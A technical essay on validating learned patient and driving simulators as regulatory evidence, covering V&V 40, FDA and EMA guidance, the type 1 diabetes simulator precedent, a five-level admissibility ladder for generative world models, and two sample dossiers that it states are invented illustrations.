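Medical regulators start from a narrower question than whether a simulator is accurate. They ask what someone will use it to decide. The approach comes largely from V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. A developer first states the question the model helps to answer, then the *context of use*, meaning what the model does and how its output fits with the other evidence. From these, the developer judges the *model risk*, which has two parts:

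- *Model influence* is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence.
- *Decision consequence* is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Nearly the same two considerations decide how closely a European assessor examines a driving simulator. If researchers use a learned simulator of sepsis patients to pick three dosing plans for a laboratory study, its influence is moderate and a mistake wastes their time. If a hospital used the same simulator as its only evidence for a new dosing rule, both influence and consequence would be as high as they can get. The second use needs far more evidence, even though the simulator and its errors are the same.

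V&V 40 breaks credibility into 13 factors, such as numerical error, the quality of the real measurements, and the relevance of the validation tests to the intended use. It calls for more rigour on each factor as the risk rises, but doesn't set a required accuracy. The relevance of the tests is easy to neglect. For example, a heart-valve model may closely match bench tests with water and still be poor evidence about blood in a diseased artery.

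The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted much of this in its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The guidance sorts evidence into eight categories and separates fit to calibration data from validation against independent data. FDA wrote it for models built from physical or biological principles, whose equations an expert can read, and excluded purely data-driven models such as machine-learning models. A developer could still use its method for a simulator learned from hospital records.

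### Seven steps for AI in drug decisions

FDA turned to machine learning in January 2025 with a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It concerns AI that produces information for decisions about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made, and recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
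2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

In one of FDA's examples, a drug has a side effect that can kill. The developer wants to use an AI model to predict which trial participants are at low risk, so that they can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for observation. The risk of using the model is high because the model's output alone would determine who goes home, and a patient wrongly sent home could die. In another example, a model checks how full each vial of an injected drug is. Staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials, so the model has less influence.

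If the model falls short at the seventh step, the developer can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model, or abandon it for that use. In the first example, a developer could keep every participant in hospital for the first few doses and compare the model's predictions with what happened. This would be a good test, provided enough participants had the side effect.

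The draft doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs, or AI used for office work, such as drafting documents, that doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. It also doesn't set rules for systems like the AI Clinician, because software that recommends a dose at the bedside falls under FDA's rules for medical devices, if FDA regulates it at all. FDA published the draft for comment, and even its final guidance is a recommendation that companies don't have to follow if they meet the law some other way.

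### The simulator that replaced animal trials

FDA had accepted a patient simulator in place of animal tests long before any of these documents existed. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An *artificial pancreas* measures their glucose every few minutes, and a planner sets the dose from an insulin pump. Too little insulin damages the body over years, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. Researchers were therefore expected to test a new planner on animals before using it on people.

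Groups at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator to do that job. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues described it in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). Its core is a set of equations for how glucose enters the blood from a meal, how the liver releases it and how insulin removes it. The Padova group had fitted the equations to measurements from 204 people without diabetes, who ate a meal containing chemical tracers that showed where the glucose went. To represent type 1 diabetes, the researchers removed the body's insulin production from the equations and added the slow absorption of insulin from under the skin. They generated 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children, and added models of real insulin pumps and of the errors in real glucose sensors.

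Three comparisons with people who have type 1 diabetes supported the simulator:

- The virtual patients' *correction factors*, which measure how far one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar, had a similar spread to those of real children and adults.
- The simulator could reproduce glucose curves recorded in a clinical study of children.
- It could also reproduce curves from adults whose blood sugar researchers had deliberately lowered.

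This evidence showed that the virtual population was about as varied as the real one, though not that a given virtual patient matched a given real one. Variety was arguably what the task required, because a planner that works for an average patient may be dangerous for someone unusually sensitive to insulin. A trial on a handful of dogs would be unlikely to include a comparable case, and this weakness was probably the best argument for replacing such trials with the simulator.

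In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator only as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of such planners. Success in the simulator could support an application to begin a human trial, but it couldn't show that the planner worked in people. Kovatchev and colleagues stated that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in patients. They valued the simulator for trying extreme situations and ruling out bad designs early.

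The human evidence then came in stages. Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues (2010), in *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*, tested a planner designed entirely in simulation on 20 adults in hospital. Compared with the patients' usual treatment, it cut night-time episodes of low blood sugar from 23 to 5 and raised the time spent in the target range overnight from 64% to 78%. A trial of 20 people supervised by doctors can't show that a device is safe at home. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested a later system from the same line of research in a six-month randomised trial of 168 people. Participants using the system increased their time in the target range from 61% to 71%, while the control group stayed at 59%.

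A 2014 update to the simulator changed how it represents low blood sugar, the most dangerous condition for a patient on insulin, and added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. A 2018 update extended it from a single meal to a whole day, because sensitivity to insulin changes between morning and night. Simulated results from the original version would have been weak evidence about low blood sugar or about changes in insulin sensitivity over a day.

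This precedent is limited, because the FDA accepted simulation only in place of animal testing, and the next test still took place under close supervision, where errors in the simulation's results could be caught. Glucose is also unusually convenient to simulate, since a sensor measures it every few minutes and the patient's response to a dose shows within hours. The researchers got their equations from experiments that traced glucose through the body, so they didn't have to infer insulin's effect from doctors' past choices. A sepsis simulator learned from hospital records has none of these advantages.

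### Predictions inside a randomised trial

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has accepted a use of learned patient models that limits the harm an inaccurate model can do. In September 2022, it issued a favourable opinion on PROCOVA, a method from the company Unlearn.AI. A model trained on past patients predicts how each participant in a new trial would fare without the new drug (often called a *digital twin*). The trial still randomly assigns real people to the drug or the control group. Statisticians then use the predictions to account for some of the differences between patients, which makes the drug's effect easier to detect.

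The gain follows the earlier formula for control variates. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real outcomes, 750 patients give the same precision as 1,000 would without the predictions.

Random assignment limits the harm a bad model can do. Patients in both groups get their predictions from the same model before treatment starts, so on average its errors can't favour the drug. Suppose the researchers recruit 750 patients because they expect a correlation of 0.5, and the predictions turn out to be worthless. The trial is then as precise as an ordinary trial with 750 patients. It might miss a real benefit, which is a serious problem, but the chance of declaring a useless drug effective is no higher than before.

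The EMA's opinion covers randomised trials in the middle and late phases of testing, with outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as a memory score. It doesn't cover replacing the control group with predictions, where the model's error would directly affect the estimate of the drug's effect. If untreated patients lose 10 points on a memory test and the model predicts that they will lose 12, a drug that does nothing would appear to prevent 2 points of loss.

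## What a generative simulator would have to show

A manufacturer could submit a generative simulator for approval in Europe today, because Part 4 of the European Commission's regulation applies to any simulation model. Most of the requirements suit simulators that engineers build from equations, and some fit a learned video model better than others.

### Requirements that carry over

Version records are the easiest to keep. The manufacturer can store the model's weights, the software that runs it and all the settings, and label every simulated test with them. Repeating a test exactly takes more care, because a video model usually starts from random noise and engineers have to store the number that generated it. They may also need the same hardware, because graphics chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change how the result is rounded. In a closed-loop test, a tiny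 difference in one image can change the planner's next action and then the rest of the run. If the manufacturer also stores the images, an engineer can find where a repeated run first differs from the original.

Some checks for numerical error also still work. Many video models turn noise into a finished frame in a series of small steps. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model that needs as few as four steps per frame. A developer could run the same merge with eight. If the van brakes with four steps but not with eight, the test result depends on how coarsely the frames were calculated.

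### Requirements that fit badly

Code verification is much less informative for a learned simulator. Engineers can show that the software multiplies the weights correctly, but the weights determine how the simulated drivers behave, so correct code can still run a model in which vans brake far too readily.

Part 4 also requires the manufacturer to search widely for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour, and suggests measuring how many combinations the search has covered. In a hand-built simulator, the inputs are a list of numbers such as speeds and gaps. A video model may accept any image or written description, so there is no obvious list to cover. *WM-Cov* (2026) addresses the adequacy of tests in such simulators and notes that most research instead judges the generator by qualities such as realism and controllability.

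Calibrating each important parameter has no clear meaning for a neural network, because its weights don't correspond to quantities such as a driver's reaction time. An engineer can compare the simulated drivers' reaction times with recordings. But if the simulated drivers react half a second too fast, the engineer can't correct this by changing a single number. Retraining the network might fix the problem but also change other behavior.

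The manufacturer must also document the data behind its simulator. A company that builds on another company's video model may not know what data that model was trained on. Part 4 allows outside products if the manufacturer explains why it trusts them. But if the list of training videos is incomplete, the drives used for validation could be among the unlisted ones, and the model might reproduce them from memory. The safest remedy is to validate on drives recorded after training ended.

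Retraining a generative simulator makes earlier evidence harder to reuse. If engineers change the tyre model in a conventional simulator, they can repeat the tyre tests and keep most of the other evidence. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so earlier comparisons with reality apply only to the old version. The manufacturer can test the new version without repeating the real drives, by feeding it the recorded actions and comparing the results with what happened. But if developers do this for 20 versions and keep the one that matches best, they have fitted the simulator to those drives and need new ones to test it.

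That leaves scenes the simulator invents, for which no recording exists.

### The five levels of admissibility

In an ordinary simulated test, engineers have already checked the simulator, and only the planner is in question. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a generative simulator is itself an unverified learned system, so its reliability must be established before its results can count as evidence about a planner. They propose five levels that a simulator must meet in order.

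| Level | What the developer can claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks plausible, which supports no claim about a planner | Scores for visual quality and consistency over time |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions produce correspondingly different rollouts | Tests of whether rollouts follow commands |
| L2: envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within a stated range of conditions and up to a stated horizon | The training envelope, a limit on drift, and a way to detect and refuse anything outside the envelope |
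| L3: failure-attributable | Failures at the edge of the envelope and beyond are visible, and the developer can tell whether the simulator or the planner caused them | Known signs of failure outside the envelope, and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the envelope, good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

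A verdict would count as evidence of safety only at L4. The levels draw on older practice, including the assessment of simulators for a stated use and ISO 21448's treatment of operating limits. The main change is that the developer has to validate how the simulated world responds to the actions the tested planner chooses.

### Vista and Epona on 400 clips

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two public driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They had each model continue 400 nuScenes clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, each along a given path. ACT-Bench's network then estimated which manoeuvre the generated car made and the path it took.

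| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, adjusted to give more weight to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Share of commanded manoeuvres carried out | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of rollouts ending within 3 m of the commanded end point | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Longest horizon with an average distance of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

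Vista had better visual scores, but Epona followed commands much better. Vista's lead on the first visual score was only about 5%, and Epona was slightly ahead on a third measure, the realism of the car's paths. The difference in following commands is less likely to be due to chance, which would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points with 400 clips per model. So even if we treat the two models as visually equal, we could not have predicted from their images that Epona would follow commands far more often.

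The comparison has some weaknesses. The Vista videos came from ACT-Bench's published set, while the researchers generated Epona's themselves and had to convert the commands into a different format. They checked their scoring by reproducing Vista's published result, but the conversion could still have affected Epona's. The network that estimated the paths also makes errors. Comparing two models can show that visual quality and how well a model follows commands may diverge, but not how often they do.

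L1 is easy to reach. Oefinger and colleagues pass a model if it carries out significantly more commands than the one in eight expected by chance. With 400 clips, about 16% would be enough. Vista passed although only 8% of its rollouts ended near the right place. Both models also did badly at starting from rest and stopping, and a planner's ability to stop is one of the main things a safety test has to check.

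The horizons overstate how long the car stays within 1.8 metres of its commanded position. The researchers chose that limit, half the width of an American lane, so that the car would stay in its lane, but they applied it to the average distance over the whole rollout up to the horizon. This average grew roughly in proportion to time, at about 1.06 metres per second for Vista, so the distance at any moment was about twice the average up to then. Vista's car was therefore typically about 3.4 metres from the commanded position after 1.6 seconds, and Epona's was about as far off after 3.2 seconds. That is nearly a full lane width, although some of it lies along the road, and many clips were worse than average. Even Epona's horizon is shorter than a five-second merge.

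These distances compare the generated car's motion with its command, not with how a real car would have moved, as Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't test L3, L4, or the detection and refusal that L2 requires. They call the levels an initial proposal and say researchers still need to establish whether they are sufficient and in the right order.

### How different physics simulators really are

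A developer can measure a generative simulator's gap from reality by starting it from the first seconds of a real drive, giving it the car's recorded actions and comparing the result with what happened next. Oefinger and colleagues call the gap immeasurable because no recording exists of the futures the simulator invents, but that problem arises only when the planner does something the recorded car didn't do.

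Physics simulators have that problem too. No recording exists of a crash that engineers invent in CARLA, and the drivers in conventional traffic simulators follow simple rules that may not match how people respond to an unusual merge. A rule-based driver that always makes room would let an unsafe merge pass the test, just as a generated driver would.

A physics simulator gives better grounds for predicting conditions that haven't been tested. If its braking equation matches track tests at 20 and 30 metres a second, an engineer has good reason to trust it at 25, because the equation and the tyres are the same. A neural network could be right at both speeds and wrong in between, since it doesn't have to apply the same rule at every speed, though it would probably be nearly right for something as well recorded as ordinary braking. The advantage of equations is largest for conditions that few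 logs contain, and it mostly disappears for human behaviour, for which nobody has reliable equations.

A developer can recover some of this advantage by using a generative model for only part of the simulation and validating each part separately. The simulated interactions with other drivers would still need to be checked against evidence from real traffic.

The ladder concerns verdicts that a developer wants to count as evidence of safety, so it doesn't require a simulator to reach L4 before anyone may use it to look for faults. Such a requirement would make cars less safe, because it could keep developers from using a simulator that finds real faults. Even a simulator at L1 may be worth running for this purpose.

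### Detecting what lies outside the envelope

At L2, the simulator must not give a verdict when a test goes outside its envelope. Engineers write down a conventional system's envelope in advance, for example dry roads and speeds below 30 metres a second. A learned simulator's envelope depends on what its training data happened to contain, so a developer needs a way to estimate it for each scene.

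Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals that need no knowledge of the right answer:

- The developer converts the predicted latent state into an image and back again, and measures how much it changes. A scene unlike the training data tends to change more.
- The developer measures how much the prediction is still shifting in the last steps of generating a frame.
- The developer repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures how much the results disagree.

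All three signals rise in scenes with a lot of motion, so the researchers divide each by the amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences from 200 games and simulated control tasks, each signal tended to rise with the rollout's real error. The errors were concentrated in situations with little training data.

In one of their examples, a model shown an unfamiliar maze may draw the player in the right place but surround it with the walls of a maze from its training data. A driving simulator could similarly turn an unusual junction into an ordinary one, and a developer who checked only the generated scene might notice nothing odd. The developer should therefore also compare the generated scene with the original.

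Current detectors are far from reliable. *MEND* (2026) reports a score of up to 0.80 for a detector that doesn't use the actions, which means that, at best, a randomly chosen false prediction gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen sound one 80% of the time. If both sets of warning scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that catches 95% of the false predictions would also reject about two-thirds of the sound ones. A looser threshold would keep more sound predictions but let more false ones through.

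Oefinger and colleagues suggest *conformal prediction* for setting the threshold. Suppose a developer computes the warning score for 999 scenes from inside the envelope and refuses any new scene that scores above the 990th. If new scenes from inside the envelope resemble the 999, at most 1% of them will be refused by mistake. This guarantee doesn't limit how many scenes from outside the envelope will get through.

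Scarce data is only one source of error. None of these signals would reveal the confounding in the earlier hospital example, because every repetition would give the same wrong prediction.

Refused tests also have to stay in the results. Suppose a planner attempts 10,000 simulated merges, and the simulator refuses 500 while the other 9,500 end safely. The developer can't count the 500 as safe, or drop them and report a perfect record. The planner may have left the envelope because it was driving dangerously, so those 500 need another kind of test.

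### Failures and transfer to reality

Few driving simulators have anything like the evidence for L3 and L4, but recent work on robots suggests what that evidence might include. For L3, *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether a world model reproduces the errors a robot makes, the stage of the task at which it fails, and the small changes in a scene that turn success into failure. It found substantial gaps in all seven models. A simulator could therefore predict roughly the right number of failures and still lead engineers to fix the wrong fault.

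In several of these studies, the errors make the robot look more successful than it is. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. Further training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although this error was measured against another simulator. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models made tasks look easier than they were on real robots, but the comparison used only five real trials per task and policy.

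*ProWorld* (2026) has stronger evidence of transfer. Across 12 combinations of robot policy and task, its simulated success rates correlated at 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. That correlation looks like L4, but the line fitted to the results predicts a success rate of about 19% for a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time. The prediction would have been about 26% before the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data.

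A high correlation is therefore too weak a requirement for L4. *GigaWorld-1* states a better aim, which is to preserve the ranking, predicted success and risk profile of the tested policies, but its key measure is also a correlation. To support a safety claim, L4 would need a limit on how far the simulator can underestimate real failures.

The order of the top two levels is also debatable. *ProWorld* measured transfer to reality without a procedure for attributing failures, so on a strict reading it can't reach L4. That seems harsh for a claim about average success, but it is more reasonable for a safety claim, because a developer who can't tell which failures the simulator caused may dismiss a real fault as a simulator error.

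### Proofs inside a world model

Simulated tests try a limited number of situations. Formal verification aims to prove something about every situation in a given range. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, applied it to a car that approaches a stopped vehicle in CARLA and brakes according to its camera. A small learned model replaces the camera, drawing an image for each distance and speed. The car must avoid a collision and end up no more than 3.5 metres from the other vehicle. The proof works like this:

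1. Take a range of starting conditions, such as distances of 6 to 8 metres and speeds of 6 to 6.4 metres a second.
2. Calculate limits on every pixel that the model could draw for that range.
3. From these, calculate limits on the braking command, and then on the car's next distance and speed.
4. Repeat this for 20 steps, or two seconds.
5. If everything within the limits meets the requirement, the whole range is safe. If nothing does, it is unsafe. Otherwise, split the range and try again.

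The limits widen at every step because each calculation must allow for the worst case. After 800 seconds of computing, the method had settled 44% of the starting conditions.

This model is deterministic, so it draws exactly one image for each state. Geng and colleagues chose this design because earlier models also took random numbers with no physical meaning, and allowing for all their possible values made the limits much wider. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that a model with one image per state leaves out changes in the environment. Their model takes a few extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of light. They settled more than 80% of the starting conditions in a braking test with colour images. The two braking tests differ, so the percentages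 don't show which method is better.

Both methods prove properties of the car with a learned camera model in place of its real camera. Geng and colleagues state that their proofs don't yet extend to the real system. If the learned camera draws a stopped vehicle too clearly, the proof can be correct and the car can still crash. Both methods also use hand-written equations for the car's motion, so they wouldn't help with a van driver's response to a merge. Where a proof succeeds, though, the developer no longer has to worry about untested cases within the model and can concentrate on whether the model is accurate.

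### Sample dossier: a motorway cut-in

The next two dossiers are illustrations with invented numbers, and no regulator has reviewed them. In the first, another vehicle moves into the car's lane a short distance ahead, and the car has to brake.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context of use | Find the combinations of gap and closing speed that leave the planner least room, and support the claim that it keeps a safe gap in the rest. Track tests continue. |
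| Envelope | Dry motorway in daylight, one car or van cutting in, own speed of 20–30 m/s, closing speed of up to 10 m/s |
| Horizon | 3 seconds from when the other vehicle crosses the lane marking |
| Real comparison data | 300 cut-ins on a track, recorded after the simulator's training ended, with the planner under test driving |
| Acceptance threshold | In none of the 300 does the simulator overstate the smallest gap by more than 2 m |
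| Refusal rule | No verdict if conditions leave the envelope, a warning signal exceeds its limit, or the planner does something absent from the track tests, such as swerving onto the hard shoulder |
| Margin | The simulated gap must be at least 4 m where a real gap of 2 m would be safe |
| Trigger for revalidation | Retraining, new generation settings or cameras, a changed planner, or a real cut-in with an error above 2 m |
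| Claims not supported | Safety in rain or at night, safety around motorcycles, the behaviour of drivers behind, the severity of a crash, or a crash rate below 1 in 100 cut-ins |

The horizon follows from the manoeuvre. Suppose the car closes at 10 metres a second, starts braking after 0.7 seconds and slows by 5 metres per second squared. It stops closing after 2.7 seconds, by which time the gap has shrunk by

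10 × 0.7 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 17 metres

If the gap starts at 20 metres, 3 metres remain. The simulator shows no collision, but the run fails because the required gap is 4 metres. At a closing speed of 6 metres a second, the gap shrinks by 7.8 metres and the run passes easily.

If none of 300 cut-ins has an excessive error, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that such errors occur in at most 1% of similar cut-ins. As with the paired merges, extra simulated runs can't lower that limit. The simulator is useful for running tens of thousands of combinations and identifying which ones engineers should test on the track.

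The dossier would also cover only part of what European approval requires. The European Commission's cut-in tests include motorcycles and bicycles where suitable test targets exist, as well as cut-ins so close that no system could avoid a collision. To simulate those, a developer would have to extend the envelope and collect new comparison data.

### Sample dossier: a vasopressor dose

In the second illustration, researchers have several rules for adjusting noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, and want to discard the worst before testing any on patients. A simulator trained on hospital records predicts how changing the dose would affect blood pressure.

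| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context of use | Reject unpromising rules before a supervised study. The simulator can't approve a rule, and doctors decide every dose in the study. |
| Envelope | Adults with septic shock who already receive 0.05–0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and a single change of at most 0.05 |
| Horizon | 1 hour after the change |
| Real comparison data | 400 patients in hospitals that supplied no training data, each randomly assigned to one of two doses that their doctor considers acceptable |
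| Acceptance threshold | The simulated difference in average blood pressure between the two doses is within 3 mmHg of the measured one |
| Refusal rule | No verdict if the patient or dose is outside the envelope, a recent pressure reading is missing, or the prediction breaks a known physiological limit |
| Margin | 5 mmHg |
| Trigger for revalidation | Retraining, a new patient group, a change in usual care or measuring equipment, or bedside results outside the margin |
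| Claims not supported | Better survival, safety beyond one hour, effects on the kidneys or heart, the best dose for a particular patient, or the safety of leaving doses to the software |

The comparison data come from random assignment because ordinary records would be confounded. Before starting a new study, the developer could also try to refute the simulator with existing records, as Cornish and colleagues did with Pulse.

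The margin combines two possible errors. If patients' blood pressure changes vary with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, comparing two groups of 200 measures the difference between the doses to within about 2 mmHg, with 95% confidence. The simulator may differ from that measurement by another 3 mmHg, so the margin is 5 mmHg. If doctors would accept a fall of at most 8 mmHg compared with the usual dose, the researchers subtract the margin and discard any rule for which the simulator predicts an average fall of more than 3 mmHg.

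The refusal rule uses the kind of physiological limits that Chen and Zhu recommend. These limits supplement the randomised comparison but do not replace it.

Chen and Zhu also warn that a model trained on biased records could predict worse outcomes for under-represented groups for reasons unrelated to their physiology. The 400-patient study could easily miss this error in a small group. If only 20 of the patients are from one group, split evenly between the doses, the study measures the effect in that group only to within about 9 mmHg. That uncertainty is larger than the whole margin, so the developer would have to recruit more patients from the group or exclude it from the envelope.
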